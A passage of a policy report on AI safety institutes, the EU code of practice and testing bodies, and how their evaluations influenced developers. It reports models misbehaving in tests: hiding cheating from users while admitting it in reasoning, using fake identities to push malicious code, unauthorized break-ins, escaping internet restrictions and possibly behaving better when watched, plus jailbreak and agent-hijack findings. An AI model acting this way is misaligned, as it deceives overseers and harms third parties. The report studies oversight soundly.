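The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sets the criteria itself, though it has to justify them to the AI Office. This is the chapter's main weakness, because the developer is judging its own model and may be in a hurry to release it.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. A developer must bring them in before releasing a model unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. Where appropriate, the evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas the US order of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days for government access and no minimum.

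The AI Office receives a report on the model by the day the model is released. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can look at some of the evidence as well as the scores. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. The office may then read the full report only after the public has started using the model.

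After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

Incident reporting is a good example of what the code adds to the law. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

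| Incident involving the model | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The chapter also has exemptions that could cover more models over time. For instance, a developer does not have to apply the security commitment to a model less capable than some model anyone can download, so more private models could qualify as open-weight models improve.

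### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) dates the announcement to 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication. None of the large Chinese developers is on the Commission's list of signatories either.

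A company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, but a new version applies only to companies that sign again. If the office proposed much stricter commitments, it could lose signatories.

### What signing gains

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The Commission and the AI Board have found the code adequate for this purpose. For companies that follow it, the Commission says it will focus on checking whether they keep their commitments.

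A developer that does not sign the code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares these measures with those in the code. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore have to make this comparison. The Commission also warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

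Following the code does not give a developer a presumption of compliance, although UGGC Avocats told readers that it should. In the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, the legislature said that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant such a presumption (Council of the EU, 2026). Under the code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A harmonised standard would protect a developer better than the code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The Commission would have to overcome that presumption to win a case. Developers of models with systemic risk may rely on the code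 "until a harmonised standard is published", according to myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*.

Late standards can delay a law. The Council of the EU's text cites late standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems.

The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, Article 56 still lets it make common rules of its own.

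Even so, the AI Office treats the code as more than advice. Mätzler infers from the office's first requests for information that it expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with all three chapters in another way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a statute, by examining its wording, context and purpose, and adds a detailed checklist for developers.

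Developers that sign the code can still face questions from the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both received further questions in November about their models' break-ins. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies that refused to sign have received more requests, because the Commission has not named the recipients. Christoph argues that a visible difference in treatment would give more developers a reason to sign.

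The act does not specify whether a developer's commitments under the code should lower or raise a fine. A developer that kept its commitments could ask for a smaller fine, while one that broke them would find it hard to claim that it did not know what the Commission expected.

### NIST guidance and federal purchasing

The United States has no law like the AI Act to give force to its center's guidance. Even so, in 2025 the Department of Commerce wanted the center to work with another part of NIST to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

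NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the center. It dates from January 2023 and describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The center's own drafts are more specific to frontier models and cover subjects such as preventing their misuse and, most recently, measuring uplift.

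State laws already give NIST's work some legal effect. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds a violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognized framework. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not require them to adopt any particular standard. The center's guidance could gain influence through this law if developers and officials come to regard it as a national standard.

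Federal purchasing could have a stronger effect. NIST's cybersecurity framework began in 2014 as voluntary guidance for industry, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. The center's memorandum with the General Services Administration, which arranges many government purchases, could lead to a similar requirement for AI. So far, the memorandum does not bind any seller. A developer would have to meet the center's criteria only if an agency wrote them into its contracts.

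In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Those conditions came from an executive order against what Trump calls "woke AI", not from the center's security tests. They show that purchasing rules can reach developers quickly, but also that the White House can use such rules for purposes unrelated to safety.

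### AI Verify and Singapore's frameworks

AI Verify is a testing framework that Singapore's IMDA launched in 2022. A company uses it to assess its own AI system against 11 principles, including fairness, security and human oversight. Software tests technical properties such as robustness, and a checklist covers the company's procedures. The company gets a report that it can show to customers. The framework has no pass mark, and the IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

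The original software was better suited to systems that classify or predict than to chatbots. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that the IMDA set up to develop the tools with industry, released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing applications built on large language models. The toolkit includes benchmarks and red-teaming tools.

Singapore has also published voluntary governance frameworks for generative AI and AI agents. The first, from May 2024, covers nine areas, including incident reporting, independent testing and ways to trace AI-generated content. The second, from January 2026, advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It is aimed mostly at companies that deploy agents, so it affects model developers mainly through what those customers demand.

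The IMDA has worked to make AI Verify useful abroad. In 2023, the IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk" that matches AI Verify's checks to parts of the American risk framework. Another document maps the checks to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A company that has completed AI Verify can reuse some of that work when it seeks ISO certification, but an outside auditor must still certify the company.

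No Singaporean law protects a company because it has completed AI Verify. A company under investigation by the data protection commission could present its AI Verify report as evidence that it took care, and the commission could decide how much weight to give it. The Monetary Authority's proposed guidelines may increase demand for AI Verify, since banks will want evidence that they control the AI they use, but a bank could accept a different test.

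### Canada's voluntary code

Canada's government published its code of conduct for advanced generative AI in September 2023, while the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was before Parliament. Signatories promise to assess risks before release, test their systems against attacks, help people identify AI-generated content and monitor for harmful uses. Companies whose systems are available to the public promise more than those with a few business customers.

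Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus were among the first to sign, but the largest American frontier developers were not. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian company Shopify, publicly refused and argued that Canada needed more builders rather than more referees.

The government meant the code to serve until the act took effect, but the bill lapsed and no law has taken the code's place. In 2025 the government published a guide for managers of AI systems, which explains how to apply the code but adds no penalty for failing to do so.

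Two other legal routes exist, but neither makes the code mandatory. In one, Canada's Competition Bureau could pursue a company for misleading the public if it advertised that it followed the code while ignoring it. Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The bureau would have to show that the claim was materially misleading, which would be difficult if the company had only made a vague promise to manage risk. This route would not reach a company that never signed the code, because it would have made no such claim.

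Canada also binds developers indirectly through federal purchasing. A Treasury Board directive from 2019 requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated systems that make or support decisions about people. Departments must also keep the right to test any commercial software they use for such decisions, so a supplier that wants the contract has to accept that right. The directive does not cover a general chatbot that a department uses to draft emails, and it gives the Canadian institute no role in testing.

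### Certification in France

LNE, one of INESIA's four members, has offered certification for AI since 2021. Its auditors check how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems against LNE's own published criteria. The certificate covers the company's procedures and does not establish that a particular model is safe. Companies do not need it to sell AI in France.

LNE's experience could have binding effect through a different kind of assessment. Some high-risk AI systems, such as those in many medical devices, need approval from a "notified body", an independent organization that authorities have authorized to check products. GMED, an LNE subsidiary, is already a notified body for medical devices. According to the Council of the EU's text, the 2026 amendment lets bodies authorized under existing product laws also assess the AI in those products if they meet certain requirements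 on independence and competence. They have 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act.

If such a body refuses approval, the manufacturer cannot legally sell the product in the EU. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products, without outside approval, if they follow harmonised standards, which are voluntary. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, covering all of the act's requirements for such AI.

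This route covers products but not the frontier models inside them. INESIA's other evaluation methods could influence model developers if the AI Office adopted them for its own tests, but no law requires the office to do so.

### The international network

All five governments belong to the network that grew out of the Seoul summit. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" and more accurately describes the members' joint work.

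In the network's first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "hallucinations", in which a model invents information. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes might give the same model different scores even if neither had made a mistake. Because Llama was an open-weight model, the testers did not need access to anything Meta had kept private.

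In a later exercise, in 2025, the members examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. They were again mainly comparing methods and did not certify any agent as safe.

In February 2026 the network published a consensus statement on evaluating AI. The statement is not a treaty. Institutes face no penalty for departing from it, and it gives members no right to each other's test results or to developers' models. If several institutes follow it and test in the same way, a developer may be able to prepare once for all of them, and will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming one institute's unusual method.

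Christoph expects that other members could build on the information developers produce for the EU, if it proves useful. The network could also influence what developers do for the EU. Under the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, companies identifying systemic risks must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter names the network, under its old title, as an example. If the office endorsed the network, OpenAI or Google could therefore have to consider a joint finding by institutes that cannot give orders in its risk assessment for the EU, though it would not have to agree with the finding.

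## Money, staff and independence

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff. The US center had about $15 million to spend in that fiscal year, a third of it borrowed. The budgets of the five bodies are hard to compare because some cover a whole research center and others cover only its AI safety work.

| Body | Money | What it covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | $10 million a year, plus $10 million lent over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | The center's own work, within NIST's larger AI budget | Less than a third of the British institute's (July 2026) |
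| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024; C$2 million more in December 2026 | Both research streams, including funding for outside experts | Many researchers work for universities or the National Research Council |
| Singapore institute | About S$10 million a year, from a founding grant of S$50 million | All of the Digital Trust Centre's research, not only AI safety | University employees |
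| INESIA | No separate budget | Its four members pay for the work themselves | The members' employees |
| AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Enforcement, safety, research and the promotion of innovation | 145 (July 2026), including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance |

### What the money pays for

Congress gave the US center $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a ceiling. The 2026 wording, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of it through the center.

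The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced it as part of $13.8 million for the Commerce and Energy Departments. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the loan was meant mainly for testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the center's present mission. It covered the period to 30 September 2026. In November AP put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

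IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimates that even a minimal center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked would need $84 million.

The British institute already has about that much. AP puts the US center's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the US center's funding. The ratios differ because AP left out the loan and Transformer counted it, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

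More money would not immediately solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty", which he said would also take resources.

Canada and Singapore spend broadly similar amounts, but on narrower tasks. Neither institute has to assess every important American and Chinese model, which the US center is supposed to do. INESIA's costs are harder to judge because LNE's evaluators and ANSSI's security specialists also do other work. The size of its four members is therefore a poor guide to how many people test frontier models.

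The AI Office has more staff than its funding would suggest, but only about half of them, 72 people, work in the safety and compliance units, the two closest to enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that about 35 people worked on enforcement itself. A month later the office sent questions to more than 30 companies. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU's budget procedure. If all of them went to the safety and compliance units, those units would have 110 people.

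### The US center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job. The department gave a different account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Neither account mentions any fault in Burns's work.

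MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. It is fair to be concerned when someone who will oversee tests of a developer's models used to work there. The EU's rules for outside evaluators also count recent contracts with developers against them. But the center could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models. Some officials blamed the White House's action on the feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Other developers had reason to worry that the government's dispute with Anthropic could affect who tested their models too.

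In May the department deleted its announcement of the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, less than a week after publishing it. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error message where the page had been, and the department gave no reason. The Journal later reported that the White House had ordered the deletion while it finished its executive order on testing. The deletion removed the fullest official description of the agreements but did not cancel them.

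In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing assessments of models while they carried out the order. The center kept testing models, but some officials resented the instruction because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a separate clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over who should lead the response to AI risks. The halt may therefore have had as much to do with rivalry between officials as with secrecy.

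It was also incomplete. On 17 July the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute and released six days later, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

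The center published both assessments after the June instruction and has since put out its draft guidance on measuring uplift, so AP's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. However, both assessments were of Chinese models, and American ones appeared only for comparison. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. An American developer that submits a model today has less reason to expect the public to read the results, good or bad.

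Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has a budget of $1.85 billion. The president appoints the NIST director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The president can still dismiss the director after confirmation.

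AP dates the questions from members of Congress about publication to August, but Republican senator Ted Budd had written to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" and argued that its public findings helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). On 3 August, the five U.S. senators who wrote about the Anthropic order also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking.

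In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify by 1 September the changes of director, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports (Khanna 2026). Khanna also objected that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan called for the center to study them and publish "as appropriate". Khanna treats Fall's departure as a removal by the White House, like Burns's, but the evidence is weaker in Fall's case, since the department described the departure as a resignation.

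By the autumn the White House was taking a direct part in running the center. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it, in about April according to CNA. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the plan to have senior staff report to the two men. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account fits what CNA had reported from a different source.

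### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics of the new arrangement told AP that the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the industry. Nobody has published evidence that it has done so. More immediately, political officials can now see a result and object to it before Congress or the public hears of it. Because the reporting is informal, outsiders would also find it hard to tell who had made a decision.

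Others argue that the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. Their argument is supported by what happened in June, when the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's Fable 5 paid little attention to the center's test. Those people might at least listen to the center if its staff talked to them every day. Kratsios, one of the two officials now overseeing the center, has already told Congress that it needs more resources.

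The British institute also works closely with the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. The institute's findings still appear in developers' safety documents, which suggests that testers can have political access while their work remains visible to the public.

The U.S. center has gained access, but nothing protects its results. Congress, not the White House, sets its budget, so the promised money is uncertain. Officials have also shown that they can stop a report. The case for keeping the center close to government would be much stronger if it had a fixed right to publish, except for details that would help an attacker.

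Developers have mixed interests in the center's role. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve it, and a company under suspicion benefits from a technically competent body that can confirm its safeguards work. During the dispute over Fable 5, a published assessment could have helped Anthropic or the government, depending on its findings. A developer on good terms with the White House has less need of such an assessment.

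### The AI Office and the commissioners

The AI Office is also part of a political executive, the European Commission. The Commission appoints the Office's head, and the commissioners, who are mostly former politicians, decide on fines. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is responsible both for enforcing the AI Act and for making European technology companies more competitive, and these aims can conflict when the developer under investigation is European.

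The office's officials have more protection than the American center's leaders. EU law forbids commissioners and their staff to take instructions from any national government. The Commission cannot dismiss a career official at will, although it can move officials to other posts and retire its most senior managers early. A new Commission could replace the head of the office but would find it harder to do so within four days.

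Trade policy can still affect enforcement under these rules. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up an antitrust fine for Google during tariff talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. A commissioner might similarly delay a decision against an American AI developer, but would need colleagues' support to block it.

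Publication is a weak point in the EU too. The Commission can evaluate a model without announcing the evaluation. Anyone can ask for documents under the EU's transparency law, but it has exceptions for investigations and commercial interests. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office but cannot make it publish a finding.

### Canada, Singapore and France

The Canadian institute's researchers are more independent than its managers. The institute answers to the minister, who will receive its report on OpenAI first and can decide how much of it to release. The experts whom CIFAR funds mostly work at universities and can publish their research without asking the minister. A 2018 federal policy, adopted after complaints that an earlier government had silenced its scientists, also lets scientists at the National Research Council speak publicly about their own research. That freedom does not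 cover a developer's confidential information.

Singapore's government does not employ the institute's researchers, but it has influence through funding and the IMDA. The institute publishes the studies it conducts with foreign partners, but these compare testing methods and are less likely to embarrass a company or a minister than a report that a particular new model is dangerous. If a developer gave the institute an unreleased model, the contract could also limit what the researchers published.

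The government chooses the heads of Inria and LNE, two of INESIA's four members, and directly controls the other two, though INESIA itself has no single head whom a minister could remove. Inria's scientists have the strongest claim to speak freely, since French law protects researchers' freedom of expression in their work. ANSSI can keep a finding secret for national security reasons.

LNE also faces commercial pressure, because a client that pays for a test can normally decide whether anyone else sees the results. If LNE gave a large client a poor mark, it might lose that client's next contract. A publicly funded institute does not have that problem, but it has to keep the goodwill of whoever approves its budget.

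## What developers changed, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults that the US center and its British counterpart found in their products, in one case within a business day. In 2026 both companies held back models or took them offline, but the known causes were requests and orders from other parts of the US government, or a company's own tests.

### Four signs of influence

An institute has influenced a developer if the developer did something it would not otherwise have done. The table lists four signs of influence, from weakest to strongest. Each can have a cause other than the institute.

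| What the developer does | Why it may show influence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an institute access to a model | The institute sees what outsiders normally cannot | Free expert testing; good relations with a government that is also a customer |
| Publishes more about its models | Customers and critics can check its claims | Existing company policy; laws elsewhere, such as California's |
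| Fixes a fault that the institute found | The product is different because of the institute's work | The developer might have found the fault itself or heard of it from someone else |
| Delays or withholds a release | The developer gives up revenue | Pressure from another part of government; technical problems; fear of lawsuits or bad publicity |

Most of the evidence comes from developers, who choose which findings to publish and like to present cooperation as a success. Some effects also go unrecorded. For example, a developer that expects a hard test may fix a problem before handing over the model. The known cases therefore show that institutes sometimes make a difference, but not how often.

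### Access

On 12 September 2025 both companies described their work with the US center and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could also read internal documents about the safeguards and see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempted attack.

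OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the British institute, including access to unreleased prototypes of safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

No law required either company to do this. Anthropic also lists METR, a nonprofit with no governmental power, among the organizations that test its models, so fear of regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Developers get skilled testing from all these organizations and can tell customers about it.

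### Published test results

Developers usually publish a report with each major model, and several of these reports include the British institute's results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 covers three kinds of British test:

- **Hacking.** The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.
- **Alignment.** The institute found no confirmed case in which the model sabotaged safety research unprompted. In separate hacking tests, the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples.
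- **Monitoring.** When the institute set the model impossible goals, it often played down or left out its cheating in messages to the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning.

Some of these findings are unflattering, so OpenAI was not using the institute only for praise. But the same report includes tests by three private evaluators, METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, so OpenAI would probably have published outside results even without government involvement.

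The US center's work is less visible than the British institute's. As Transformer noted, the reports on GPT-5.6 and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't credit the center with finding any vulnerabilities, but that is a poor basis for ranking it below the British institute. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-5.5 has a section on the center's hacking tests beside one on the British tests. The two later reports came out in June 2026, the month officials told the center to stop publishing assessments, so the center may have given the companies findings that they did not feel free to publish.

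### Faults that developers fixed

In July 2025 the US center tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The center found two security flaws that it at first thought attackers could not exploit, then found a way to combine them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report.

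The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. From May to August 2025, its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained some classifiers. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker. The company adds that some of the earlier failures would have been much harder to find without the testers' special access.

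Government testers also found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these, but it redesigned its safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic credits the US and British bodies jointly, so outsiders cannot tell which of them prompted the redesign.

These are the best-documented effects of any institute without binding powers. However, developers have their own reasons to fix vulnerabilities that criminals could use, and Anthropic also runs public programs that invite outsiders to report them. The institutes found the vulnerabilities and did not have to overcome much resistance to get them fixed. A costly change that a developer did not want would be stronger evidence of influence. Anthropic's redesign comes closest to this, though Anthropic does not describe it as unwelcome.

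A case from 2026 is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes 122 hacking tests in which the British institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to persuade the person in charge of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the person refused. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring.

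Anthropic was already reviewing its security tests because it had found three break-ins by its own models, so it might have made these changes anyway. The design of the British test may also have contributed to the unauthorized actions. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 took two of them, notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

It is also uncertain how much newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. In the second case, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

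### Delayed and withheld releases

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the request of two White House offices. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The US center did not cause this delay or the shutdown of Fable 5 that month, which followed an export order.

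OpenAI also canceled a release without any known government request. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

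The British institute published a study of that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in the institute's simulations GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier models. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI may have known of similar results when it decided to cancel the next version's release.

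But the shared date does not show that the study influenced OpenAI. The company credited its internal tests, and other pressures could also have made it more cautious. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and gained access to websites of the Australian government and the United Nations. The European Commission was questioning the company about safety. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

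An alarming test result did not stop the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The British institute tested the model, with its safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network designed to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model gained control of the target in every completed run, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. GPT-5.6 had failed every time. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

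OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published these results. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports OpenAI's statement that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the model was released with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. The test may have helped OpenAI decide how strict to make them. But OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 with safeguards against hacking, so having them on GPT-6.2 Astra does not prove that the institute had an effect.

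The published test had a clearer effect on the British government's advice. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design of the simulated network, urged British organizations to reassess their risks. An institute can therefore be useful even if the developer releases its model unchanged.

### Whether capacity can replace law

The British institute cannot give developers orders, but it has far more staff and money than the US center, so it is a good test of whether money and expertise can make up for a lack of binding power. In its work on biological safeguards, these resources allowed for weekly meetings over several months, so its testers could find a fault, wait for OpenAI's fix and attack the new version.

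The institute lost some of its access in September 2026, even though it was as capable as before. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar American organizations did get access.

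Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. Possible reasons include its pause on outside hacking tests and pressure from Washington. Restricting access to selected American organizations does not explain the change, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 the same way and the British institute could still test it.

Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

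The US administration has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's access recovered because of this reversal, and it later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release.

A British law requiring access would have strengthened the institute's position, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have faced a request from their own government to withhold the models. They might have delayed their British launches to avoid breaking the law. Even the EU has no general right to test a model before its release. A legal right to access would help more after a launch, when a company that refused could lose customers in that market or face a fine.

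An institute's capacity can therefore replace law when a developer wants to know about a fault and is willing to fix it. It is a poor substitute when the developer or its home government does not want the institute to see the model, or when a finding would mean giving up a profitable release.

### What the AI Act has added

The EU's effect is hard to separate from what developers were already doing. The code of practice requires companies with the most capable models to have a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks they test for and how they respond. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the AI Act entered into force. For these companies, the code partly turned an existing practice into a commitment that the AI Office can check. The code may have required more of other signatories.

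Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to publish such frameworks and to report on new models. A company that has expanded its documents since then may be responding to California's requirements as much as to the EU's.

Incident reports have a clearer link to the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their models' break-ins to the AI Office because the act required it. They had also disclosed incidents publicly, so the act mainly added the office's power to demand answers to further questions.

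Compliance has been weaker where developers had less reason to act on their own. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, about 20 companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a year after the duty to do so began for new models. This suggests that a legal duty without a penalty was not enough to make these companies comply.

The European Commission says its dialogues with developers were meant to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it does not name any developer that changed its practices as a result. Developers may have made changes that are not public, since they send much of their documentation to the AI Office in confidence.

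Other EU laws have delayed AI products. In June 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after a request from the Irish data protection regulator. The same month, Apple said it would hold back AI features in the EU because of the law on competition in digital markets. These cases show that companies will delay a European launch for legal reasons, but they are not evidence that the AI Act has delayed one.

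### American evaluations of Chinese models

The US center has no testing agreement with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it can test DeepSeek's open-weight models without one. It can influence the company only through publicity.

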